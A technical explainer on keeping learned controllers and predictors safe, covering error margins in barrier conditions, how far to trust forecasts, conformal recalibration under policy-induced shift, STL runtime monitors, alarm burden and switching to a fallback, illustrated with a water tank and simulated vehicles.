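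The controller has to check the condition with predicted states, which may be wrong. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, derive the margin that this requires. Let $e_k$ be the error in the present state and $e_{k+1}$ the error in the next one, and let $L_h$ be the most that the score can change per unit of change in the state. The true next score could be lower than predicted, and the true present score could be higher:

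$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge h(\hat{x}_{k+1}) - L_h\lVert e_{k+1}\rVert, \qquad h(x_k) \le h(\hat{x}_k) + L_h\lVert e_k\rVert$$

The condition therefore holds for the true states if

$$h(\hat{x}_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma)\,h(\hat{x}_k) \ge L_h\big(\lVert e_{k+1}\rVert + (1-\gamma)\lVert e_k\rVert\big)$$

In the tank, $L_h$ is 1. If the level reading can be wrong by up to 1 cm and the one-minute forecast by up to 1.5 cm, the margin with $\gamma = 0.2$ is $1.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.3$ cm. At a measured level of 90 cm, the next predicted score must be at least $8 + 2.3 = 10.3$, so the controller has to lower the water by at least 0.3 cm.

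The controller can hold the water steady at up to 88.5 cm, where the score $h$ is 11.5 and equals $0.8h + 2.3$. In general, the steady distance from the limit is the margin divided by $\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ makes the approach gentler but leaves more of the tank unused. With $\gamma = 1$, the water could stand at 98.5 cm, but the controller might then have to stop a fast rise within a single minute.

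The tank's inlet takes four minutes to close, so the score has to include the water that will still come in after the command. At an inflow of 1 cm a minute, the score becomes $h = 96 - y$. A one-step check with the simpler score, which leaves out this water, would act too late.

### Checking at the machine or in the remote planner

Beger and colleagues studied where to put this check when a powerful remote computer plans the motion and a small local one drives the machine. The local computer has fresh measurements but checks only one step. The remote computer plans ahead, but it has to estimate the machine's current state from old measurements.

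With the same margin, the local check tolerates a larger disturbance than the remote check. If the process neither amplifies nor shrinks errors and $\gamma$ is 0.2, a known delay of three steps reduces the disturbance the remote check can tolerate to about 16 per cent of the local figure, even for the first step of the plan. A delay of six steps reduces it to about 8 per cent.

The simulated robot arm had three joints and had to reach two points in turn without touching two round obstacles. The third arrangement in the table uses both checks. Each row covers 50 runs, and the cost measures how well the arm followed its task.

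| Delay | Safe runs: local | Remote | Both | Average cost: local | Remote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, known | 98% | 92% | 100% | 14.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 ms known, up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 300 ms, known | 96% | 72% | 100% | 14.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 250 ms known, up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 64% | 100% | 18.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

The local check was nearly always safe but inefficient, because it corrected the motion late and abruptly. In the median run, the arm came within 0.03 mm of the safety boundary, which included a 5 mm allowance around each obstacle. The remote planner steered the arm smoothly around the obstacles but became much less safe as the delay grew. Combining the two kept the motion efficient and prevented violations in all 200 runs.

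If those runs are treated as one sample, the violation rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The simulations also used the plain barrier condition, without the error margin, so they support the arrangement but do not test the guarantee. In the full design, the remote planner has slack, and the local check takes over whenever the planner uses that slack or fails. The guarantee depends on the local computer always having a safe command available. Beger and colleagues reserve part of the motors' range for this but leave calculating the size of that reserve to future work.

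### How far to trust a forecast

Within its safety limits, a controller must still decide how strongly to act on a forecast. Fully following a good forecast lets it perform almost as well as if it had known the future, but fully following a bad one can make it perform very badly.

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies this choice for a linear process whose cost is a weighted sum of squared states and commands. The controller computes the usual feedback command, $-Kx_t$, and adds a correction for the forecast disturbances, multiplied by a trust parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It ignores the forecast at $\lambda = 0$ and follows it completely at $\lambda = 1$.

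The competitive ratio measures a controller's performance as its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. A controller is $\beta$-consistent if this ratio is at most $\beta$ when the forecast is exact. It is robust if the ratio stays below some fixed number however bad the forecast is. A controller that trusts the forecast fully is perfectly consistent but not robust, and one that ignores the forecast is robust but gains nothing when the forecast is good.

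A simplified tank illustrates the trade-off. The level is at its target of 96 cm, a storm is forecast to add 10 cm, and the controller drains $10\lambda$ cm beforehand. The penalty is the squared distance from the target after the storm.

| Trust $\lambda$ | Level if the storm comes | Cost | Level if it does not | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 cm (overflow) | 100 | 96 cm | 0 |
| 0.5 | 101 cm (overflow) | 25 | 91 cm | 25 |
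| 1 | 96 cm | 0 | 86 cm | 100 |

If the storm comes with probability $p$, the average cost is lowest at $\lambda = p$. Li and colleagues likewise found that the best trust depends on the forecast error, which nobody knows in advance, so they also designed a version that adjusts $\lambda$ during operation. They prove that its competitive ratio is at most

$$1 + \frac{O(\varepsilon)}{\Theta(1) + \Theta(\varepsilon)} + O(\mu_{\text{Var}})$$

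where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the forecast errors change the commands, and $\mu_{\text{Var}}$ measures how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. The middle term levels off as $\varepsilon$ grows, so even terrible forecasts cannot raise the ratio without limit. In tests on robot tracking and electric-vehicle charging, this version did nearly as well as the best fixed $\lambda$ chosen in hindsight.

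The last term matters for safety. If forecasts have been good for weeks, $\lambda$ will be high when the first bad one arrives. The notation also omits constants, which could be large.

A more basic limitation is that the model does not constrain the state, so the theorem bounds cost but does not rule out overflows. In the table, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a cost of 25 whether or not the storm comes, but in one case water goes over the rim. An engineer should therefore apply the tightened limits first and use the trust parameter only to choose among the commands that satisfy them. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with constraints, and the controller again learns the trust parameter as it runs.

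The two guarantees also do not cover the most common case, a forecast that is slightly wrong. Li and colleagues first tried a controller that follows the forecast until the observed error passes a threshold, then ignores it. This controller is consistent and robust, but it makes poor use of moderately accurate forecasts. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that even the best possible pair of guarantees need not ensure good performance when errors are small.

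### When the controller changes what it predicts

Calibration assumes that the next run will resemble the recorded ones, but a controller that uses a new bound can change the conditions, which is called policy-induced shift. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a car that passes close to them, and many step back. The engineers calculate a bound from those records and give it to the car, which now keeps a greater distance. The pedestrians no longer step back, so the forecast errors change and the bound may be too small or too large. Recalculating the bound changes the car's behaviour again, and the problem repeats.

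In the tank, the shift also removes evidence, because nobody can score a forecast once the inlet has closed. Suppose the forecast is 88 cm and the water would reach 98 cm with the inlet open, but the controller closes the inlet a few minutes later in response to a newer forecast. The engineer has to discard a run that would have shown a 10 cm error, so the records lose exactly the cases in which the forecast was far too low.

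The bound can change considerably as a result. In the earlier example with 199 runs, the 99 per cent bound was 10.1 cm. If the inlet had closed during the two worst runs, 197 would remain and the bound would be 9.4 cm. The trip level would rise from 89.9 to 90.6 cm even though the predictor was no better. If the plant has a flow meter, the engineer can correct for this by adding back the water that the closed inlet kept out. No such correction is possible for pedestrians, because nobody can calculate what a person would have done if the car had driven differently.

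### Recalibrating after each change

Three recent methods handle this circular dependency by repeating the calibration. They collect runs under the current controller, calculate a new bound, change the controller, and collect runs again.

Binny and Dixit start with no margin. In each round, their method calculates a bound for every step ahead, mixes it with the previous round's bound to avoid sudden jumps, and gives the result to the planner. It stops when the bound hardly changes between rounds. The proof of convergence assumes a contraction, meaning that any change in the interactions leads to a smaller change in the next round. The safety guarantee applies only after convergence, so the earlier rounds, the first of which has no margin, should be run in a simulator.

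In the main test, simulated vehicles had to cross a circular area. A run succeeded if the controlled vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nothing collided. A miss means that a vehicle was outside its predicted region.

| Vehicles and method | Collisions | Successes | Misses (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | 43% | 57% | – |
| Two, calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% (15%) |
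| Two, repeated calibration | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% (15%) |
| Two, repeated with retraining | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% (15%) |
| Three, no margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Three, calibrated once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% (10%) |
| Three, repeated calibration | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% (10%) |
| Three, repeated with retraining | 0% | 97% | 7.1% (10%) |

Calibrating once produced a region that was far too wide with two vehicles and far too narrow with three. Policy-induced shift can therefore make an old bound either too cautious or unsafe. Repeating the calibration brought the miss rate much closer to its target in both cases, though the best results with three vehicles also required retraining the predictor.

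The contraction assumption is doubtful in the harder case, which has three vehicles. The method without retraining met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit kept running it, the regions began to change again. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe, including the first. They start with a radius $r_0$ around each predicted path that is large enough to be safe, and shrink it carefully. In round $j$, calibration gives a bound $q_j$ that is valid for the present plan. The next plan could make other road users move differently, so the next radius adds an allowance:

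$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1} - r_j\rvert$$

The sensitivity $\kappa$ limits how far other road users' paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. When $q_j$ is below $r_j$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}$$

With a present radius $r_j$ of 2 m, a calibrated bound $q_j$ of 1 m and $\kappa = 0.25$, the next radius is 1.2 m. Shrinking the radius straight to 1 m would leave no margin for the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan. If $q_j$ is above $r_j$, the radius has to grow to $(q_j - \kappa r_j)/(1 - \kappa)$, which requires $\kappa < 1$.

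If $\kappa$ is correct and the planner finds a plan, each round meets its safety target with a chosen confidence. Convergence is proven only for $\kappa$ below one third.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90 per cent coverage target, the radius settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds before recovering. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 and a more efficient path, but coverage also fell sharply. This was a severe test because the predictor, by design, did not model the pedestrian's reaction to the car.

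In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, and the reward for progress rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. However, every method tested avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear, so the test shows a gain in efficiency but no difference in safety. It also used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is outside the range of the convergence proof.

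The weakest part of the argument is the sensitivity $\kappa$, which assumes that plans and reactions change gradually. A slightly larger radius may make a car wait instead of passing in front of a pedestrian, who may then cross instead of stopping. Such an abrupt change can make $\kappa$ very large, or mean that no finite value works.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to teams of robots without a central computer. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so the method gives each mission a single score per type of robot. If there are five robots of one type and one may exceed its error bound, the score is the fourth smallest of their errors. The robots calculate the scores and bounds by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and the result is never too small even if they stop before their estimates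 agree.

The update again adds an allowance for the change in margins, this time for all robot types together. If no set of margins satisfies the conditions, the team returns to its initial margins, which must be safe whatever has happened since. Each robot type then meets its coverage target with the chosen confidence.

In the simulations of carrying a load, flying in formation and tracking a target, coverage stayed above the intended 90 per cent. In the formation test, a version without the allowance fell below 90 per cent after its first update, and fewer of its robots avoided collisions. For the load, Cherenson and Panagou derived sensitivities of 0.106 and 0.324 from the equations of motion, and none of their simulated changes exceeded them. They state the values for the other two tests without giving a derivation.

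Those values also determine how fast the method can learn. In the formation test they were 9.4 and 10.3, so each update required 300 missions and could close at most about a tenth of the gap between the present margin and the calibrated bound. With a sensitivity of 1 or more, the margins cannot grow step by step, because the allowance grows at least as fast as the margin, so the team has to return to its initial margins if errors increase.

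| Method | First margin | What the engineer must know | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binny and Dixit | None | Each round changes the interactions less than the last | After convergence |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Large enough to be safe | How far others' paths move when the plan changes | Every round in which a plan exists |
| Cherenson and Panagou | Large enough to be safe | How far the errors grow when margins change | Every update, for each robot type |

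For a safety function, a guarantee that covers every round is worth the slower start. But all three studies are simulations with targets of 85 or 90 per cent, and stricter targets require far more data. For a miss rate of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use requires about 15,000 runs in every round, while the rule in Cherenson and Panagou's method requires 299.

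### The cost of caution

A wider margin prevents some accidents but also makes the system less useful, and sometimes it creates new dangers, such as a stalled vehicle that another vehicle can run into. In the two-vehicle test by Binny and Dixit, the method that calibrated once had no collisions in 200 runs, but in 19 of them the vehicle failed to reach its goal in time, sometimes because the two vehicles blocked each other. The method with retraining had three such failures and three collisions. Retraining is therefore the better choice only if a collision is less than about five times as bad as a stalled vehicle, which few people would accept. The difference of three collisions may be due to chance, but the higher success rate alone does not show that retraining is better.

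Caution can add little to a journey when the controller applies it only where there is danger. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated camera-based cruise control in different weather. Their software estimates the range of states that could have produced the camera's output. If that range includes a dangerous state, the car acts on the riskiest one, and otherwise it drives as usual. The correction made 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. The other 12 remained unsafe, which Miao and colleagues attribute to estimated ranges that did not contain the true state.

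On a power grid, caution means scheduling generation that nobody needs. The most cautious load forecaster in Hong and Lee's test had an average excess of 2,027 MW. An operator who scheduled generation to match its forecasts would have a surplus of about 17.8 million megawatt-hours in a year.

Margins can also grow without anyone intending it. If the sensor engineer adds 2 cm for drift, the forecasting engineer adds 9 cm from errors that already include the drift, and the control engineer adds another 3 cm to be safe, the plant loses 14 cm. Engineers should record which error each margin covers, so that nobody counts the same error twice.

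People may also respond to needless interventions by weakening the safeguard, as Uber's engineers did when they added the one-second braking delay. Suppose a cautious trip level prevents 99 per cent of overflows, but operators tire of needless closures and bypass it 5 per cent of the time. It then prevents about 94 per cent, while a less cautious setting that operators leave on prevents 97 per cent. The loss could be greater, because operators are most likely to bypass the valve when the tank is often nearly full.

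A smaller first response can reduce needless closures without reducing the margin. The tank's controller could halve the inflow when the forecast passes 88 cm and close the inlet only at 91 cm. Many forecasts would then fall again before reaching 91 cm, so an operator would have less reason to switch the safeguard off.

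## Monitoring forecasts in operation and handing over to a fallback

The controller's margins protect the tank only while forecast errors stay within the bound that engineers calculated beforehand. A dirty sensor or an unusual storm can push the errors past that bound, so a system in service needs two monitors. A violation monitor predicts whether the process is about to break a safety requirement, and a trust check tests whether the predictor is still reliable.

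The two alarms require different responses. After a violation alarm, the tank's inlet should close. After a trust alarm, a simpler controller should take over. The water may be far below the rim, but the absence of a violation alarm is no longer evidence of safety, because the violation monitor uses the same doubtful forecasts. If the software merged the two alarms, an operator could not tell which situation had arisen.

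### A requirement with a margin

A violation monitor needs an exact statement of the requirement. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. "The level stays below 100 cm for the next ten minutes" becomes

$$G_{[0,10]}\,(y < 100)$$

where $G$ means "always" and the brackets give the time window in minutes. A trajectory either meets this requirement or breaks it, but STL also defines a satisfaction margin, which measures by how much. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, give the rules for calculating it. For "always", the margin is the smallest distance to the limit at any time in the window:

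$$\rho = \min_{i=0,\dots,10} (100 - y_{k+i})$$

Suppose the level is 84 cm now and the predictor forecasts that it will peak and then fall as an outlet pump starts. The table shows every second minute, and the levels it omits are no closer to the rim than those shown. Its last two columns are for one of the monitors described below.

| Minute | Forecast level | Distance to the rim | Error bound | Worst-case distance |
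|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 cm (measured) | 16 cm | 0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| 2 | 86 cm | 14 cm | 2.4 cm | 11.6 cm |
| 4 | 89 cm | 11 cm | 4.8 cm | 6.2 cm |
| 6 | 92 cm | 8 cm | 7.2 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 8 | 91 cm | 9 cm | 9.6 cm | −0.6 cm |
| 10 | 89 cm | 11 cm | 12.0 cm | −1.0 cm |

The satisfaction margin of this forecast is 8 cm, from minute 6. If the peak were 103 cm, the margin would be −3 cm.

STL can also express requirements that a single limit cannot. "Eventually" takes the largest value in a window instead of the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. For example, an engineer could require that whenever the level passes 92 cm, it drops back below 92 cm within five minutes and stays there for another five. Cairoli and colleagues also describe a margin in time. For the condition that the level is below 100 cm, this margin is the number of minutes until the level reaches 100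 cm, which engineers can compare with the inlet's four-minute closing time.

### Two conformal monitors

A forecast margin of 8 cm is reassuring only if the predictor rarely overstates the margin by 8 cm or more. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) proposes two monitors that allow for this error. Both are based on the conformal procedure of sorting errors from recorded runs.

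The direct monitor applies the procedure to the satisfaction margin itself. The score for each recorded run is the forecast margin minus the actual margin, so a large score means that the forecast was too optimistic. If the 99 per cent bound on these scores is $C = 7$ cm, the monitor clears any forecast with a margin above 7 cm, including the one in the table, and raises an alarm for the rest.

The indirect monitor first bounds the error at each minute and then calculates the margin for the worst levels within those bounds. In the table, the worst-case margin is −1 cm, so this monitor would raise an alarm. It is more cautious because it divides the tolerated miss rate among all the steps and assumes the worst at each one, but it also shows which steps cause the alarm. Here the forecast peak at minute 6 is acceptable, and the alarm comes from the uncertainty about minutes 8 to 10. The scaled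 errors that Cleaveland and colleagues use would make these bounds tighter.

Dividing the miss rate also requires many more runs. Lindemann and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With a total miss rate of 5 per cent, each step was allowed only 0.025 per cent, which requires at least 3,999 runs. They had 5,680, so the bound at each step was the largest error recorded at that step. For a simulated car in a long bend, they had 200 calibration runs, enough for at most ten steps at the same total miss rate. They tested only the direct monitor on the car.

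In the aircraft test, the direct bound held in 96 of 100 new flights, close to the 95 per cent target. No flight that either monitor cleared went below the limit. For the car, the bound held in 95 of 100 runs with each of two steering controllers, and the monitor wrongly cleared one run in total. These counts are weak evidence of usefulness, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would never wrongly clear anything.

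The guarantee has a gap that matters for rare accidents. What the proof limits is the share of all runs in which the forecast is too optimistic by more than $C$. For a 1 per cent miss rate, it follows that

$$P(\text{cleared and overflow}) \le 0.01$$

If the tank overflows in only one ten-minute period out of 1,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies this inequality, because it wrongly clears only 0.1 per cent of periods. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that the monitor catches any particular share of overflows.

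An engineer who needs such a guarantee can calibrate on dangerous runs only. The procedure sorts the forecast margins of runs that ended in an overflow and sets the alarm level so that at most 1 per cent of future overflows would have a larger margin. Lindemann and colleagues cite earlier work that used conformal prediction in this way to limit missed alarms. Calibration requires at least 99 overflows, which have to come from a simulator, so the result depends on how realistic the simulated storms and faults are.

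Both monitors use an ordinary trajectory predictor, so an engineer can change the requirement without retraining the predictor. The engineer only has to recalculate the margins of the recorded runs and, for the direct monitor, the bound $C$.

### Forecasting safety in simulators and from camera images

Another approach is to train a network to forecast the safety margin. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) did this in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A neural network uses the camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the monitor forecasts the true distance and heading error for the next three seconds. The monitor uses the camera network's recent outputs, recent safety values, and conditions such as cloud cover. It does not need access to the internals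 of the camera network, which often comes from another company.

The monitor outputs quantiles and raises an alarm when a chosen quantile crosses the limit. The table shows the results for heading error with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the best of four forecasting networks. Each figure is an average over 30 training runs, and counts are of single time steps.

| Quantile that triggers the alarm | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | False alarms |
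|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.804 | 0.618 | 867 | 345 |
| 95% | 0.515 | 0.815 | 420 | 1,753 |
| 97.5% | 0.451 | 0.857 | 326 | 2,386 |
| 99.5% | 0.308 | 0.932 | 154 | 4,809 |

As the monitor catches more violations, each additional one brings steadily more false alarms. Moving from the median to the 95 per cent quantile adds about three false alarms per additional violation, while the last step in the table adds about 14.

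For distance from the centreline, the same network at the 99.5 per cent quantile caught practically every violation with a precision of 0.924, three times as high as for heading. It raised 4,026 false alarms, nearly as many as for heading. The precision was higher mainly because the test data contained roughly 20 times as many distance violations as heading violations. The same monitor is likely to have lower precision in a plant where violations are rarer than in either test.

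Some systems have no measured safety value to feed into such a monitor. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents ways to predict safety from camera images alone. A monolithic predictor assigns a safety label directly from past images. A composite predictor first forecasts future images in compressed form, and a separate evaluator then labels the forecast. The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical cars that had to keep to one lane.

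The most important error for safety is labeling an unsafe situation as safe. The table shows how often the predictor made this error with the racing car.

| Predictor | 60 frames ahead | 120 frames | 180 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic, convolutional network | 27% | 39% | 54% |
| Composite, LSTM | 17% | 24% | 35% |
| Composite, VQ-Transformer | 18% | 27% | 36% |

None of these is good enough to be the only protection. The VQ-Transformer had the best F1 score for the racing car at every horizon (94.6 per cent at 60 frames), but it labelled almost a fifth of the unsafe situations as safe.

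Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better over long horizons. That holds for the best composite predictor on the racing car, but the evidence from the physical cars is weaker. On the physical cars, the monolithic convolutional network matched the VQ-Transformer's F1 score to two decimal places at both 60 and 90 frames, though the match may also come from a figure copied into the wrong row.

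One cause of error is that forecast images look different from real ones. On normal racing images, the evaluator labelled 0.4 per cent of unsafe cases as safe. On forecast images that had drifted far from the training data, it mislabelled 53 per cent. Adjusting the evaluator during operation reduced this to 7 per cent. The software makes several altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it, and changes the evaluator's network slightly so that it gives a confident and consistent answer for all of them. For the cart, the error rate fell only from 22 to 17 per cent. The method's weakness is that the network can become confident and consistent about a wrong answer.

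The predictors can also output a probability of staying safe, with a conformal bound on its error. The bounds held slightly more often than their 95 per cent target, but they averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car and apply to groups of similar predictions, not to single ones. When the forecast is 99 per cent safe, the system could therefore stay safe in only 90 per cent of similar cases. A bound this wide is too coarse for the tank, where the inlet should close at a 1 per cent risk.

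### Checking the predictor itself

Every violation monitor described so far fails without warning when its predictor goes wrong. The most direct way to check whether a predictor is still reliable is to compare its last forecast with what happened. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual suggests that the model no longer fits the process.

The tank's ten-minute forecast yields a residual only after ten minutes, and only if the inlet stayed open, whereas a one-minute forecast yields one every minute. Suppose the one-minute residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and a change in the inflow makes every one-minute forecast 0.5 cm too low. The ten-minute forecast could then be 5 cm too low, but an alarm on single residuals set at three standard deviations, or 1.5 cm, would rarely go off. If the errors are otherwise independent, the average of 16 residuals has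 a standard deviation of only 0.125 cm, so a shift of 0.5 cm is easy to detect. Averaging can delay detection by up to a quarter of an hour.

A constant sensor offset does not appear in the residuals, because it shifts the forecast and the later reading equally. Detecting it requires a second level sensor or a manual measurement. A slow drift is easier to detect, because the reading can be checked against the water balance. If the reading drifts by 0.1 cm a minute, after an hour it differs by 6 cm from the level calculated from the flow meters.

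Input checks can give a warning before a forecast proves wrong. The software can look for readings that are missing, frozen, late or physically impossible, and for conditions outside the training data, such as a record inflow. Some unfamiliar conditions are harmless, so these checks also cause needless handovers.

Disagreement within an ensemble is another early sign, but it does not bound the error. In the robot-pushing task, Or compared it with residuals on proposed sequences of positions and commands, calculating several scores for 700 normal sequences and 5,250 altered ones. The transition residual is the largest difference between a proposed next position and the average prediction of five networks. In the table, the AUC is the probability that a random altered sequence scores higher than a random normal one.

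| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transition residual | 0.982 |
| Residual divided by the networks' disagreement | 0.972 |
| Largest of three scaled scores | 0.957 |
| Disagreement among the five networks | 0.828 |
| Unusual changes in position | 0.592 |

The plain residual performed better than the combined score, which is the largest of the scaled residual, the position score and a similar score for commands. Adding a weak score can make detection worse, because it may raise the combined score more for normal sequences than for altered ones. For the alarm, Or recommends choosing one score and logging the others, so that an engineer can later see what was unusual.

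The ranking may not carry over to real faults. All the disturbances were synthetic, such as a delayed stretch of positions or a reversed set of commands, and each changed either the positions or the commands but not both. This creates the kind of mismatch a transition residual measures. A fault that changed both consistently would be harder to detect. The study also does not establish how many false alarms the monitor would raise on new data.

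Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, tested monitors that predicted from incomplete, noisy measurements whether each of six simulated systems would reach an unsafe state. They also trained a rule to reject doubtful predictions. For most systems, more than 99 per cent of the predictions were right, and the rule caught nearly all the errors. Reconstructing the system's state first and predicting from that worked better than predicting directly from the measurements.

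These systems were deterministic simulations whose only randomness was measurement noise, which makes both tasks easier than in a real plant. Coverage stayed close to its target even on sequential measurements, which are not exchangeable. An engineer would also want to know how many correct predictions the rule rejects, because each such rejection may hand control to the fallback unnecessarily.

### The alarm burden

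A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for a single check can overwhelm an operator. The tank's monitor runs once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. If 0.1 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm, the plant gets

$$1{,}440 \times 0.001 \approx 1.4 \text{ a day}, \qquad 1.44 \times 365 \approx 526 \text{ a year}$$

If a monitor raises about 526 false alarms a year and there is perhaps one real event, only about one alarm in 527 is genuine, even if the monitor never misses an event. At one check a minute, limiting false alarms to one a month would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.002 per cent per check. Or's alarm threshold is the 571st of 600 normal scores, so nearly 5 per cent of those normal sequences exceed it. At one check a minute, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms a day.

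A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. How well this works depends on whether false alarms occur independently. The table compares independent false alarms with false alarms that each have an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and so come in runs of five on average. The last column assumes that each of the seven checks between ten and four minutes before an overflow has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, independently of the others.

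| Alarms required in a row | False responses a year, independent | False responses a year, in runs | Longest warning before the overflow | Chance of missing the overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 105 | 10 minutes | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | 84 | 9 minutes | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 67 | 8 minutes | 3.3% |

Successive forecasts overlap, so the column with runs of false alarms is more realistic than the one that assumes independence. In that column, a third confirmation removes only about a third of the false responses. If false alarms were independent, a second confirmation would nearly eliminate them. Each confirmation also uses a minute of lead time and makes a miss more likely. If a single cause made all seven forecasts too low, the monitor would miss the overflow under any of these rules.

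An engineer should therefore use the plant's own records to measure how long false alarms last before adding confirmations. If they typically last five minutes, it may be better to find their cause or check against a different measurement, such as the water balance. Uber's one-second suppression of braking at Tempe involved the same trade-off between fewer false alarms and a faster response.

### Switching while the fallback still works

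An alarm is useful only if something reliable can take over. The Simplex design, from the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust with a fallback controller they understand well. A decision module watches the process and switches to the fallback when necessary. Cairoli and colleagues give this switch as an example of the countermeasures that predictive monitoring makes possible.

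The fallback can recover the process from some states but not others, so the module must switch to it while recovery is still possible. The module may leave the learned controller in charge only if the fallback could still keep the process safe after one more check interval, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime.

For the tank, the fallback simply closes the inlet. Let $y$ be the measured level, $e$ the largest error in that measurement and $r$ the fastest possible rise. The inlet takes $T_{\text{close}} = 4$ minutes to close and may run at full flow until it shuts. The module checks every $T_{\text{check}} = 1$ minute. If it waits for the next check, the true level may by then be $y + e + rT_{\text{check}}$, and the water that enters during closing adds up to $rT_{\text{close}}$. The module must therefore switch now if

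$$y + e + r\,(T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{close}}) \ge 100$$

With $e = 1$ cm and $r = 1$ cm a minute, the switching level is 94 cm. The command must go out at least four minutes before the water would reach the rim. Because the module checks only once a minute, it has to act as soon as five minutes or less remain. If it waited for three alarms in a row, the first would have to come two minutes earlier, at 92 cm.

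This rule does not use the learned forecast, so it still works when the forecast is wrong, but it depends on the assumed maximum rate of rise. If a storm can raise the level by 3 cm a minute, the switching level drops to 84 cm, and the learned controller loses the use of another 10 cm of the tank. A plant could use the higher switching level on dry days and the lower one when rain is possible, provided the rain warning comes from a source other than the predictor.

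The fallback needs its own safety case. Closing the inlet does not help if water also enters through a hose, and a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a different accident. Engineers also have to decide when the fallback should return control. If the tank's module handed back control at 93.9 cm, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. Requiring a lower level, such as 88 cm, and a period of normal residuals before the return prevents this.

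### When the sensors are suspect

The switching rule depends on a level measurement, so it fails if the level sensor fails. A plant can keep a second level sensor to guard against this. Without one, the software has to estimate the level from whatever data it still treats as reliable.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn-to-Respond*, present such a method, called SeqRec, for systems in which an attacker has falsified some of the sensors. It assumes that a separate detector identifies the bad sensors and the time when the attack began. The recovery then works as follows:

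1. The software discards the bad sensors' readings from the start of the attack, including those it accepted before the detector noticed.
2. A neural network estimates the missing values from the trusted history and the commands sent since then.
3. The software combines these estimates with readings from the intact sensors.
4. A second network outputs a sequence of commands that should bring the system back to its target. The system carries out the first command, and the process repeats from step 2.

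The researchers trained both networks on normal operation only, so the method does not depend on training data from a particular attack. In one test, a simulated drone was hovering at 100 metres when its altitude reading dropped by 20 metres. Without recovery, the drone climbed above 110 metres. With the estimated state, both SeqRec and the drone's original controller brought it back to within half a metre of the target. Most of the benefit therefore came from estimating the state, although SeqRec was faster.

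That extra speed mattered in one experiment on a small four-wheeled vehicle. A false position reading, wrong by half a metre, pushed the vehicle off the centre of its track. The vehicle recovered too slowly with the original controller and hit an obstacle, but it avoided the collision with SeqRec.

The assumption about the detector is demanding. Liu and colleagues started each recovery a fixed number of steps after the attack, so their tests do not include a detector that identifies the wrong sensor. If the detector placed the start of the attack too late, the software would base its estimate on false readings. They also do not specify what the system should do after it returns to its target, but suggest that a car, for example, could drive to the shoulder and stop.

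An estimated state is good for only a limited time. Suppose the tank's last trusted reading was 90 cm, accurate to 1 cm, and the flow meters indicate that the level has stayed constant. If the uncertainty grows by 0.5 cm a minute, the possible error after $t$ minutes is $1 + 0.5t$. With a fastest rise of 1 cm a minute, the switching rule gives

$$90 + (1 + 0.5t) + 5 \ge 100, \qquad t \ge 8$$

After eight minutes, the inlet has to close even though nothing suggests that the water has risen.

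### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person is also a switch to a fallback, so the same timing rule applies. The warning has to come early enough for the person to notice it, understand the situation and act, and for the equipment to respond.

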